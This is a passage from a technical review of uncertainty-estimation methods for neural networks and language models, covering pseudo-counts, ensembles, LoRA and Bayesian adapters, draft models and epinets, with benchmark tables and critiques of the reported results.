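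The difference in counting accuracy did not always affect how well agents performed. The two methods did about equally well in the grid world and in the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, but the coin flip network did better when Lobel and colleagues made either environment more random. It also outperformed the other method on six of nine simulated robot arm tasks, with one tie, and on four of five tasks with a simulated walking robot or robotic hand.

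*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives random network distillation a firmer theoretical basis by analyzing networks of infinite width, for which training has an exact mathematical solution. In that limit, the difference between the trained network and its random target behaves just like the difference between two ensemble members. The expected squared difference between two independent members, each with variance σ², is 2σ², so half the squared distillation error estimates the ensemble's variance. A single network with K outputs gives an estimate with the same distribution as the variance of K + 1 separately trained members. With a specially built target, the errors are samples from a Bayesian posterior shifted to have mean zero.

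Zanger and colleagues checked this with small two-layer networks trained on ten data points, and the discrepancy shrank as the networks became wider. They leave the question of finite-width networks open. The question matters because the outputs are independent only if the shared layers learn no new features, and learning features is much of what large networks do in practice.

The equivalence also does not show how fast the bonus should shrink as an input is repeated. In the proof's noise-free setting, the error on a training input is zero once training has converged, however many times the input appeared. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyze how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may not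 hold for similar states.

### COPO: counting answers in preference learning

Bai and colleagues use a coin flip network in COPO, a method that trains a language model on preferences between answers. COPO starts with about 60,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and works through them in three rounds. In each round, the language model writes a new answer to each prompt. A small reward model ranks the new answer against the two existing ones, and the best and worst become the new training pair. The language model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

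Without exploration, the new answers may be much like the old ones, particularly since the model generates them without random sampling. COPO therefore adds a term that raises the probability of answers with low counts:

α × average of 1/√(N + λ)

Here α controls the strength of exploration, and λ is a small constant. The counting network takes a frozen language model's last hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers, and passes it through a layer of 32 units to 20 outputs, one for each coin. It adds about 132,000 parameters to a model with 7 or 8 billion. Computing the hidden state requires a pass through the frozen model, but DPO already runs a frozen reference model on its training answers, so some of that work could be shared.

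The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results after three rounds. In this benchmark, an automatic judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. SELM also encourages exploration, but without counts.

| Method | Zephyr 7B, adjusted win rate (%) | Llama 3 8B, adjusted win rate (%) | Llama 3 8B, raw win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
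| Online DPO | 22.19 | 33.17 | 32.18 |
| SELM | 24.25 | 34.67 | 34.78 |
| COPO | 26.91 | 35.54 | 32.94 |

COPO had the best adjusted win rate with both models, but SELM had a better raw win rate with Llama 3. COPO's advantage was greater when data were scarce. With Llama 3 and only 20% of the prompts, COPO reached 31.80%, compared with 29.25% for SELM and 28.16% for DPO.

The comparison is imperfect because Bai and colleagues trained COPO with LoRA adapters (small low-rank changes to the weights), while the other methods updated all the weights. Their test of different values of α is better evidence because those runs were otherwise alike. With Llama 3, the adjusted win rate was 33.76% at α = 0.01, 35.54% at 0.1 and 34.82% at 0.5, so a moderate amount of exploration seems to help, though by less than two percentage points.

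The bonus can also reward novelty that doesn't improve the answers. In the last round with Zephyr, the answers grew longer and the adjusted win rate fell from 27.21% to 26.91%. Bai and colleagues suggest that longer answers may have earned a bonus simply because they differed from earlier ones.

### MERCI: counting steps in reasoning

In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to mathematical reasoning and database queries. They build their method, MERCI, on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers (here eight) to each question and checks which are correct. An answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group's average, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. They also test MERCI with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

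Their theoretical argument relies on a language model's environment being predictable. Adding a token to a text always produces that text with the token added, whereas an agent in a video game may not know where an action will lead. The remaining uncertainty is about the reward, and they assume that its variance at each step is proportional to 1/N. The variances add up along an answer, so an answer of H steps with a variance of 1 each has a total variance of H and an uncertainty of √H. Adding the square roots of the variances instead would give H, which exaggerates the uncertainty of long answers.

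In practice, MERCI calculates the bonus as follows:

1. A second copy of the language model reads each answer. A small coin-flip head on its last layer, with 20 outputs, estimates 1/N at every token.
2. In the mathematical tasks, a filter keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest estimates. It then drops isolated tokens and irrelevant material such as computer code.
3. The estimates for the remaining tokens are added up and divided by the answer's length. The square root of the result is the answer's bonus.
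4. Answers with an above-average bonus for their group get a higher advantage, with a limit of half the size of the original advantage.

Because of the limit in step 4, the bonus can halve the penalty for a novel wrong answer but never make that answer desirable. The limit also reduces the bonus to zero when all eight answers are wrong, because they all have an advantage of zero. MERCI therefore cannot encourage exploration on a question until at least one answer in the group is correct, although exploration would be most valuable on unsolved questions.

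The table shows pass@k, the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model solved at least once in k attempts. The value of k was 256 for the two AIME competitions, 8 for College Math and 16 for the rest.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with MERCI | DAPO | DAPO with MERCI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
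| Minerva | 64.0 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| MATH500 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 62.1 |
| College Math | 49.2 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 50.2 |
| Published average | 65.8 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 69.0 |

The six GRPO scores average 65.2, not the published 65.8, so MERCI's improvement over GRPO is slightly larger than reported. But all of it comes from the AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each. MERCI solved three more problems than GRPO from 2025 and one more from 2024, while its combined score on the other four benchmarks was slightly lower. The improvement over DAPO is spread more widely, though three AIME problems account for most of it.

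The average success rate per attempt is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on whether the model solves a few hard problems once in 256 tries. It rose on all six benchmarks with both methods, from an average of 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO.

Before reinforcement learning, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters solved 94.6% of the database problems in the Spider test set at least once in 16 attempts. After GRPO, this fell to 82.9% because training had made the answers less varied. MERCI raised it to 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss, so much of the exploration is still missing. First-choice answers improved more clearly, from 74.7% correct with GRPO to 78.0% with MERCI.

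### How far the claims hold

Zhang and colleagues justify MERCI by arguing that the older methods do not scale to modern language models, because deep ensembles need a prohibitive amount of compute and Monte Carlo dropout adds significant overhead. Their main results compare MERCI only with GRPO and DAPO, so the comparison does not show whether a small ensemble or dropout would have produced a better bonus, or how much more compute it would have needed.

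MERCI also describes the coin flip network's overhead as minimal, without measuring it. The head is small, but the method also uses a second, large language model. For a model with N parameters, generating a token and then training on it takes about 8N operations. Having the second copy read the token adds 2N, or up to 25%, and 7 billion more parameters take up about 14 GB. If the second copy's weights also train, the extra compute is closer to 75%. One additional ensemble member would need as much memory and compute to read the same answers. MERCI avoids training that member separately, and it needs only one extra copy where an ensemble might need four. The case for low overhead is stronger for COPO, which uses a frozen model and a small head.

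Almost no long answer occurs twice, so the pseudo-counts depend entirely on which hidden states the network treats as similar. As published, COPO and MERCI do not include the frozen random network that Lobel and colleagues use to give unfamiliar inputs a high bonus. Without it, the network could treat a very unusual answer as familiar. MERCI trains its head on sample answers before reinforcement learning begins, but this only establishes which kinds of answer are common.

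A larger problem for detecting mistakes is that pseudo-counts measure novelty, which is different from the likelihood of error. A language model that has learned to add may correctly answer a sum it has never seen. It may also repeat a popular misconception that has a high count because the model saw it thousands of times in training. The 1/N rule applies to repeated, independent observations of the same quantity, and it does not depend on whether those observations were correct.

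MERCI's results illustrate the gap. The tokens with the highest estimates included new lines of reasoning, but also Python code and specialized terms. When Zhang and colleagues stopped filtering out irrelevant material, the average pass@k with GRPO fell to 63.8%, lower than without any bonus. They say the filter also has to remove rare characters generated only to earn the bonus. Neither they nor Bai and colleagues test whether low counts identify wrong answers, for example by reporting an AUROC.

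In Zanger and colleagues' infinite-width analysis of random network distillation, the variance of an ensemble depends on which inputs are in the training data but not on their labels, so in that limit even a deep ensemble measures only novelty. Real networks learn features from the labels, so their disagreement can also reflect how hard the task is. This may partly explain why ensemble disagreement predicted reducible loss in the larger public language models. No comparable result exists for the coin-flip methods.

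A count also depends on the data used to train the counting network. COPO and MERCI count answers generated during their own training, so a fact that appeared thousands of times in pretraining can still look new. That is reasonable for exploration, where the aim is to try something different from recent attempts. Estimating what a language model has not learned would require counting the pretraining data. For the 70-billion-parameter example, running the finished model over all 15 trillion tokens to obtain hidden states would take 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the original training compute. Training the counting network alongside the model would avoid the extra pass, but the hidden states it counts would keep changing.

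## Cheaper ensembles: late branching, adapters and small draft models

At least in the larger public language models, ensemble disagreement is more closely linked to error than pseudo-counts, which measure novelty. The three main ways to reduce the compute or memory an ensemble needs are to have its members share most of their training, share most of their weights, or be much smaller than the model whose uncertainty they estimate. Sharing makes the members more alike, so they disagree less. Small members disagree more, but some of that disagreement is about things the large model has learned.

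### Sharing part of the training run

Late branching trains one model part of the way, makes several copies, and finishes training each copy separately with the remaining data in a different order. If the shared part is a fraction f of a full run, training M members costs as much as

f + M(1 − f)

full runs.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement is left. They trained character-level models with up to 170 million parameters on 200 bytes of text per parameter. They branched them after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes per parameter, so the shared fraction ranged from 0.5% to 62.5%. Each branch kept the parent's weights and optimizer state. For comparison, they trained independent pairs, which had different starting weights and data orders from the beginning. Branching removed a predictable share of the independent pairs' spread (the loss reduction from pooling):

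lost share of spread ≈ 0.857 × f^0.445

For an ensemble of five, the two formulas give the following trade-off.

| Shared training | Training compute, in full runs | Compute saved | Spread lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 8% | 31% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 40% | 63% |
| 62.5% | 2.5 | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 72% | 82% |

Sharing the earliest part of training loses the most spread for the compute it saves. Sharing only the first tenth of the run saves 8% of the compute but loses almost a third of the spread. This fits the earlier evidence from image classifiers that a network settles into one region of the loss landscape early in training.

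The 90% row is an extrapolation and probably overstates the remaining spread, because the formula still predicts 14% at f = 1, where the copies are identical and cannot disagree. Large models may lose less spread than the formula predicts, however. With 62.5% of training shared, the 2.7-million-parameter model kept 25% of its spread and the 170-million-parameter model kept 38%. This trend could be partly noise, because each size had only one parent and one independent reference.

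The law describes average disagreement. If branching reduced disagreement equally at every token, the ranking of tokens would stay the same and a lower threshold would solve the problem. An equal reduction isn't a safe assumption, because the members may lose exactly the differences that would have exposed their shared mistakes.

Late branching also does not reduce the compute and memory needed for prediction. Each member has its own complete set of weights, so five 70-billion-parameter members still take up 700 GB.

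### One weight matrix for all members

BatchEnsemble removes that duplication. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave all members the same weight matrix W and let each member rescale it with two vectors of its own:

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying matching entries. The product r_i s_iᵀ is a rank-one matrix, so each member can only scale whole rows and columns of W. The layer doesn't need to build W_i, because multiplying the input by r_i, applying W, and multiplying the output by s_i gives the same result. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million weights, and each member adds only 16,384 parameters.

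Wen and colleagues report that their four-member ensemble runs three times as fast at test time as four separate networks and uses a third of the memory. The speedup comes from running all members in one batch, which does not reduce the arithmetic. As with dropout masks, batching would therefore help most when a language model generates text for a single user, and much less in prefill or pretraining.

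BatchEnsemble achieved much of the benefit of separate networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images of 100 kinds of object. Accuracy was 78.3% for one network, 80.3% for a BatchEnsemble of four and 81.0% for four separate networks. The BatchEnsemble trained for 50% more passes over the data than the single network, because each member saw only part of every batch. In English-German translation, BatchEnsemble reduced perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) only from 4.30 to 4.26, and it did not improve the translations' scores.

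The members were about as diverse as separate networks when training data were scarce. Wen and colleagues explain that a network trained on little data stays close to its starting weights, so the random differences between the members' vectors persist. Pretraining a language model on trillions of tokens is the opposite of this scarce-data case, but fine-tuning one on a few thousand examples is closer to it. Most later work on efficient ensembles of language models has focused on fine-tuning.

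### LoRA ensembles

A LoRA adapter keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The adapter therefore has r(m + n) numbers to train instead of mn, and the rank r is often 8. B usually starts at zero, so every member of a LoRA ensemble begins with the pretrained model's predictions. Their predictions then diverge during training because their A matrices start from different random values.

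Balabanov and Linander (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, attached rank-8 adapters to the query and value matrices in each of the 32 attention layers of Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. A query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and needs 65,536 adapter parameters, and a value matrix is 1,024 by 4,096 and needs 40,960. Each ensemble member therefore has 3,407,872 adapter parameters, or about 0.05% of the number in the full model. At two bytes per parameter, each member's adapters take up about 7 MB and the full model about 14 GB.

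The same design on the 70-billion-parameter example needs 16.4 million parameters per adapter. The table compares three ensembles of five.

| Ensemble of five | Training | Weight memory | Generation compute, per token | Key-value cache, per 8,192-token text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models | 5 full runs | 700 GB | 7 × 10¹¹ operations | 13.4 GB |
| Branched halfway | 3 full runs | 700 GB | 7 × 10¹¹ operations | 13.4 GB |
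| LoRA adapters | 1 full run, 5 fine-tuning runs | 140.2 GB | 7 × 10¹¹ operations | 13.4 GB |

Adapters nearly eliminate the resources needed to train and store extra ensemble members, but not those needed to run them. Each member still has to process the prompt itself and keep its own cache, so running a LoRA ensemble takes about as much compute and memory as Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes.

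Balabanov and Linander trained up to 20 members on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each. Five members gave nearly the same loss as 20, so a small ensemble was enough. Validation loss was lowest after three passes through the data. By the sixth pass the members had become overconfident, which raised the loss, though accuracy hardly fell. But their overconfidence differed from member to member, and almost all the remaining wrong answers had high mutual information, so a system could filter them out. Balabanov and Linander reported histograms but no score such as AUROC, so it is unclear how much better this filter would be than one based on a single model's entropy.

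The same ensemble answered exam questions in science and mathematics, which it had not trained on, and got about half of them wrong. Many of these wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information. Balabanov and Linander label such cases "known-uncertain", meaning that the members agree on a spread-out prediction. This agreement more likely comes from gaps that all the members inherited from Mistral-7B than from randomness in the answers, since an exam question has a definite answer.

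### Combining BatchEnsemble with LoRA

Arteaga and colleagues adapted BatchEnsemble to fine-tuning. They used Mistral-7B's pretrained weights as the shared matrix and gave each of four members its own scaling vectors. They initialized the vectors randomly near 1, since values further away would have damaged the knowledge in the pretrained weights. They then trained one LoRA adapter, common to all members, to update the shared matrix, and merged it into the matrix after training. For M members and an m × n weight matrix, each layer stores mn + M(m + n) numbers, compared with Mmn for separate models. A single A40 graphics card was enough for both training and prediction.

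They trained small classifiers to recognize wrong answers, using the ensemble's total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as inputs. They compared this ensemble with a LoRA ensemble and with repeated sampling from one model. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for each method.

| Task for the classifier | BatchEnsemble | LoRA ensemble | Repeated sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
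| Spot invented answers to unanswerable reading questions | 97.8% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Same, after fine-tuning without unanswerable questions | 62.4% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| Spot wrong answers to exam questions | 68.0% | 73.9% | 69.6% |

The high accuracy in the top row depends on how common invented answers are. If 90% of the answers were of one kind, a classifier could reach 90% accuracy without looking at the uncertainty. In the middle row, all the methods did about equally badly once the fine-tuning data contained no examples of saying "I don't know".

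On the exam questions, the BatchEnsemble answered 56.7% correctly, so always guessing "right" would give the classifier an accuracy of 56.7%. The LoRA ensemble answered 44.6% correctly, so always guessing "wrong" would give 55.4%. Using the uncertainty scores raised the classifier's accuracy above these baselines by about 11 percentage points for the BatchEnsemble and 18 for the LoRA ensemble. The LoRA ensemble's scores were better at detecting errors, but it made many more errors than the BatchEnsemble or a single fine-tuned model, which answered 56.3% correctly. Arteaga and colleagues attribute the poor answers to the strong weight decay they applied to the LoRA ensemble, so this ensemble may not be typical.

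In one of their examples, the passage did not contain the requested name and the model made one up. The entropy was 2.02 bits at the first token and close to zero at almost all the others, once the model had settled on a name. Scoring the whole answer by its average entropy would hide most of the uncertainty at the first token.

### How much disagreement adapters lose

Before LoRA ensembles were common, Gleave and Irving (2022) found in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that ensembles of reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model estimated uncertainty poorly. A reward model predicts which of two texts people would prefer. Gleave and Irving copied a pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all the copy's weights on human comparisons of summaries. They also trained most of the copies on different random halves of the data.

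They then used the ensemble to decide which comparisons people should label. With the 417-million-parameter models, they selected 4,096 comparisons out of about 93,000. Picking those on which the members' predictions differed most gave no significant improvement over picking at random.

A second experiment tested the uncertainty estimates themselves. Gleave and Irving replaced the human labelers with a reward model trained on all the comparisons, so they knew the exact probability of each label. They compared the members' disagreement with the ensemble's error, measured as its divergence from those probabilities. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variance in error.

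Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They suggested pretraining several models but did not test this. Summaries may also be an unusually hard case, because people often disagree about which one is better.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have since measured the loss of diversity directly. They froze the character-level models at the 62.5% branching point and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the rest of the data. The adapters disagreed only a quarter to half as much as full-weight branches from the same checkpoint. On held-out educational web text, the spread between adapters was only 9% to 18% of the spread between independent models. Raising the rank improved the adapters' predictions, but even at a rank of half the model's width, their spread was less than half that of the full branches.

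The experiment does not isolate rank as the cause, because the adapters also used different optimizer settings and left some layers frozen. The adapters also continued pretraining on the same kind of text, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning developers attach them after pretraining is finished. The ensemble members then start with identical knowledge from pretraining, so there is little reason to expect them to disagree more about it.

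Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about LoRA ensembles. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that Mühlematter's group found good diversity and calibration in classification tasks. But Mühlematter's group compared LoRA ensembles with an ensemble that also shared a pretrained backbone, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared adapters with separately pretrained models. Both results can be true, because adapters may be about as diverse as other fine-tuned ensembles, which are much less diverse than separately pretrained models.

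Someone who fine-tunes a model to sort insurance claims may mainly want to know which classifications the claims data leave uncertain. A LoRA ensemble can represent this uncertainty because its members differ in what they learned from those data. It is a poor way to find out which facts the pretrained model never learned.

### Bayesian adapters

One can also train a single adapter and estimate a distribution over its weights, instead of training several adapters. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives two reasons for doing this during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated but fine-tuned ones are not, and an adapter has few enough parameters to make the calculation feasible. The three best-known methods differ in how they obtain the distribution.

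**Laplace-LoRA**, the method from that paper, starts from a finished adapter and fits a Gaussian distribution around it. The covariance of the Gaussian is

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

where F measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, λ is the strength of the prior and I is the identity matrix. If the data determine a combination of weights precisely, the loss curves steeply and the variance is small. If the data say nothing about it, the variance stays at the prior value of 1/λ. The method then treats the network's output as a linear function of the adapter weights. If J contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight, the outputs have covariance JΣJᵀ, and one can sample predictions from this without running the network again. J has a row for every output. That is manageable for a question with a few possible answers, but much harder for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

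**BLoB** learns the distribution during fine-tuning. As *BLoB* (2024) sets it up, each entry of A has its own mean and its own standard deviation, while B remains an ordinary matrix. Every training step draws random numbers ε and uses the weights

W = W₀ + B(A_mean + A_sd ∘ ε)

The training objective rewards accurate predictions and penalizes the distribution's divergence from a standard Gaussian prior. Training therefore reduces the noise more where it does more harm to the predictions. For the Mistral-7B adapter described above, the standard deviations would add 2.1 million parameters to the original 3.4 million.

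**Training-Free Bayesianization** adds noise to an existing adapter without further training. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) builds on BLoB's finding that independent Gaussian noise in A is enough for useful uncertainty estimates. It uses a single noise scale and runs a binary search for the largest value that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance. This is convenient, but the amount of uncertainty then depends on the tolerance. A user who accepts a 1% drop in performance will get more apparent uncertainty than one who accepts 0.5%, even though the trained model is the same.

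The most thorough comparison comes from Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. They tested these methods on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and on related models that also read images. They included adapter ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and their own ScalaBL, which learns a distribution over only r numbers per adapted matrix. The study also shows why fine-tuned models need help with their confidence:

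| Dataset | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| Winogrande, small (common sense) | 51.1% | 76.0% | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| Circuit Logic (logic circuits) | 38.7% | 84.2% | 2.007 | 0.294 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.749 | 4.757 |

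On Winogrande, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 25 points but made the log loss much worse. Each question has two options, so a model that always gave each option a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.693. A loss of 2.614 means the fine-tuned model was extremely confident in many of its wrong answers.

Temperature scaling easily corrects much of this overconfidence without a Bayesian method. It divides all the model's output scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, which makes every prediction less extreme. In the tests on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions common in earlier studies, it was about as good as BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization at every model size. Samplawski and colleagues recommend it to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier, but it cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

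The Bayesian methods were more useful when training data were scarce. On the smallest versions of Winogrande, they had better uncertainty scores than ordinary adapters, but all the methods' scores converged as the training set grew. The Bayesian methods also responded better to damaged inputs. When heavy noise was added to medical images, they became much less certain, while ordinary adapters remained confident in their wrong answers. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

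The Bayesian methods showed their clearest advantage in active learning. Each method began with ten labeled examples of matching a graph to its equation and repeatedly chose ten more, the Bayesian methods by mutual information and the others by entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower log loss than the single-prediction methods, and ScalaBL did especially well. However, averaging ten predictions lowers log loss by itself, so the advantage may not come from choosing better examples. The result is more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's, but they measured accuracy and compared their choices with random ones.

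Training typically took only 5 to 20 minutes, so prediction uses more compute. The sampling methods ran the whole network ten times for each input, all at similar speeds. Their peak memory was about the same as for one model because the passes ran one after another. Laplace-LoRA avoided the repeated passes but was still slower than a single ordinary pass. Its memory use also grew so steeply with model size that Samplawski and colleagues regard it as a poor fit for larger models.

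They conclude that BLoB, Training-Free Bayesianization and ScalaBL are the most promising methods, and that samples from them often do better than an ensemble of separately trained adapters. But all three methods describe variation around one adapter on one pretrained model. They can improve a classifier's confidence estimates without revealing much about what the pretrained model failed to learn.

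### Random changes to a finished model

TokUR, a method from 2025, also needs no fine-tuning. According to Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, it adds random low-rank changes to a trained model's weights and runs the model several times. It then uses the variation between the predictions at each token to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

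The random changes take up little memory, and the method works on any model whose weights are available, but it still needs repeated passes through the whole model.

As with forced dropout, the score measures how sensitive a prediction is to a disturbance, and the size of that disturbance has no basis in training. In Park and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TokUR distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.782. Sensitivity is therefore related to error on this task, but it may not be a good estimate of what the model has not learned.

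### Small draft models

Park and colleagues propose replacing the repeated passes of a large model with passes of several small ones. Their idea comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. Such a system already has a small model in memory that imitates the large one.

Suppose there are K draft models with predictions q₁ to q_K. Let q̄ be their average and p the target's prediction. The estimate is the drafts' average divergence from the target, which splits exactly into two parts:

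average of KL(q_k ‖ p) = average of KL(q_k ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

This follows from splitting log(q_k/p) into log(q_k/q̄) + log(q̄/p), weighting by q_k and averaging over the drafts. The first term becomes the average of KL(q_k ‖ q̄), which is the drafts' mutual information, the usual measure of their disagreement. In the second term, log(q̄/p) is the same for every draft, so averaging replaces the weights q_k with q̄ and gives KL(q̄ ‖ p), the distance between the drafts as a group and the target.

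For example, if two drafts give a token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the target gives it 0.5, and the rest goes to one alternative, the drafts' disagreement is 0.032 nats and the distance from their average to the target is 0.193 nats. Most of the total score of 0.225 therefore comes from the distance to the target.

The method assumes that the drafts behave like samples from the target's posterior. If they did, their average would equal the posterior's average prediction, and the distance would be zero. A large distance is therefore a sign that the assumption has failed, and it may only mean that the target has learned something the drafts haven't. If three small models all give the wrong capital for a country and the large model confidently gives the right one, the score is high even though the large model has no epistemic uncertainty about that question.

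In the main experiment, the target was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the drafts were six copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Park and colleagues used the target to generate four answers to each GSM8K training problem and trained each draft on a separate part of these answers. They also trained a stand-in for p. At each step, they added random low-rank noise to the target's weights and trained the stand-in to match the noisy model's predictions. The loss is lowest when the stand-in predicts the average over all the noisy versions.

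They then calculated a reference value for the target's epistemic uncertainty from three noise-perturbed copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, rather than from separately trained models of that size. The experiment therefore tests how well the drafts predict one model's sensitivity to random noise. That may differ considerably from the uncertainty measured with an ensemble, as it did for Fort and colleagues' image classifiers.

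| Draft models | Error (RMSE) | Rank correlation with reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No additional training | 0.327 | 0.878 |
| GKD (existing training method) | 0.311 | 0.898 |
| MiniLLM (existing training method) | 0.303 | 0.899 |
| Different starting noise, same data | 0.317 | 0.916 |
| Different starting noise, separate data | 0.314 | 0.918 |
| Separate data only | 0.204 | 0.917 |

The published reduction of up to 37% in estimation error is for the bottom row relative to drafts that had no additional training. Relative to MiniLLM, the reduction is 33%. Park and colleagues attribute it to the separate training data, but the drafts with both separate data and starting noise had an error of 0.314, so separate data cannot be the whole explanation. The rank correlation improved far less than the error did, so training mostly corrected the size of the scores rather than their order.

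Detecting wrong answers depends on how well the uncertainty scores rank the answers by risk. The untrained drafts had an AUROC of 0.785, the trained drafts 0.784 and TokUR 0.782. Training did improve calibration, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual correctness from 7.6 to 5.8 percentage points, but off-the-shelf small models appear to be enough for ranking alone. The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, the entropy of the target model's predictions in a single pass.

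How much compute the drafts save depends on their size. Three TokUR passes through the target use a total of 24 billion parameters per token. Six 3-billion-parameter drafts and one target pass use 26 billion, or 8% more. The paper also gives a figure of 25% less for this set-up, which matches the total for the drafts without the target pass. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the total falls to 14 billion, a saving of 42%, and the AUROC is only slightly lower, at 0.778.

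Park and colleagues call the overhead negligible because speculative decoding already runs draft models. But a server that uses one draft would need five more to form an ensemble of six. At two bytes per parameter, six 3-billion-parameter drafts take up 36 GB, more than twice the target model's 16 GB, and each draft needs its own key-value cache. Six 1-billion-parameter drafts take up 12 GB, which is easier to justify.

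## Uncertainty from a small added head or from the last layer's features

Each draft model in an ensemble still has to process the whole text. Several methods avoid these extra passes by running the large network, or backbone, once and estimating uncertainty from its features alone. The features are the list of numbers that represents the input just before the output layer. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each token has 8,192 features, and computing them takes about 140 billion operations. A small network of a million weights, called a head, needs about 2 million operations to process them. Running a hundred such heads would add about 0.14% to the compute, and they would all share one key-value cache.

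### Epinets

An epinet is a head that takes a list of random numbers, z, as well as the features. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, define the combined output as

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ_L(φ(x), z) + σ_P(φ(x), z)

Here μ(x) is the ordinary output of the large network and φ(x) its features. The epinet consists of a trainable part, σ_L, and a part with fixed random weights, σ_P. The index z is a list of numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each value of z gives a complete set of predictions, so choosing an index is like choosing a member of an ensemble. One can draw ten indices and calculate mutual information from the ten predictions as usual.

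Training uses the ordinary log loss, averaged over a few random indices for each batch. It updates σ_L and also the large network, unless that network is already trained and frozen. Osband and colleagues stop the epinet's errors from changing the features because they found that this gave more reliable results on new data.

The fixed part, σ_P, creates the uncertainty. Suppose z is a single number with standard deviation 1, and σ_P outputs 3z for a training input and 2z for an unfamiliar one. To fit the training label whatever z is, σ_L has to learn to output about −3z for the training input, but training doesn't force it to cancel the 2z for the unfamiliar one. If σ_L outputs −0.5z for the unfamiliar input, 1.5z is left over, and the output varies with a standard deviation of 1.5. For an input similar to the training data, σ_L would cancel most of the variation. Osband and colleagues prove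 that for linear regression with suitable noise added to the labels, the result approaches the exact Bayesian posterior as z gets more dimensions. They have no such proof for deep networks.

In the paper's largest experiment, z had 30 numbers and the trainable part had one hidden layer of 50 units. An epinet of this design on the 70-billion-parameter model would need 30 outputs for each of 131,072 vocabulary tokens, which would take about 200 million weights. If the fixed part were the same size, running the epinet for ten values of z would add about 6% to the compute for each token. It is unclear whether 50 hidden units would be enough for a model that large.

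### What joint predictions reveal

Osband and colleagues evaluate epinets by their joint predictions, which assign a probability to several labels at once. Their example is a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network gives each label a probability of 0.5, either because people really disagree about the drawing or because the network has not yet learned what it shows. The two situations look the same until one asks for the labels that two different people would give:

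| Situation | Both rabbit | Rabbit, then duck | Duck, then rabbit | Both duck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People disagree about the drawing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The network has not learned the answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two members predict 90/10 and 10/90 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

If people disagree, learning that one person answered "rabbit" leaves the predicted probability that the next person will also answer "rabbit" at 0.5. If the network merely lacks the answer, that one label raises the probability to 1. For the two ensemble members in the bottom row, it rises to 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. A larger change in the prediction after one label means there is more to learn.

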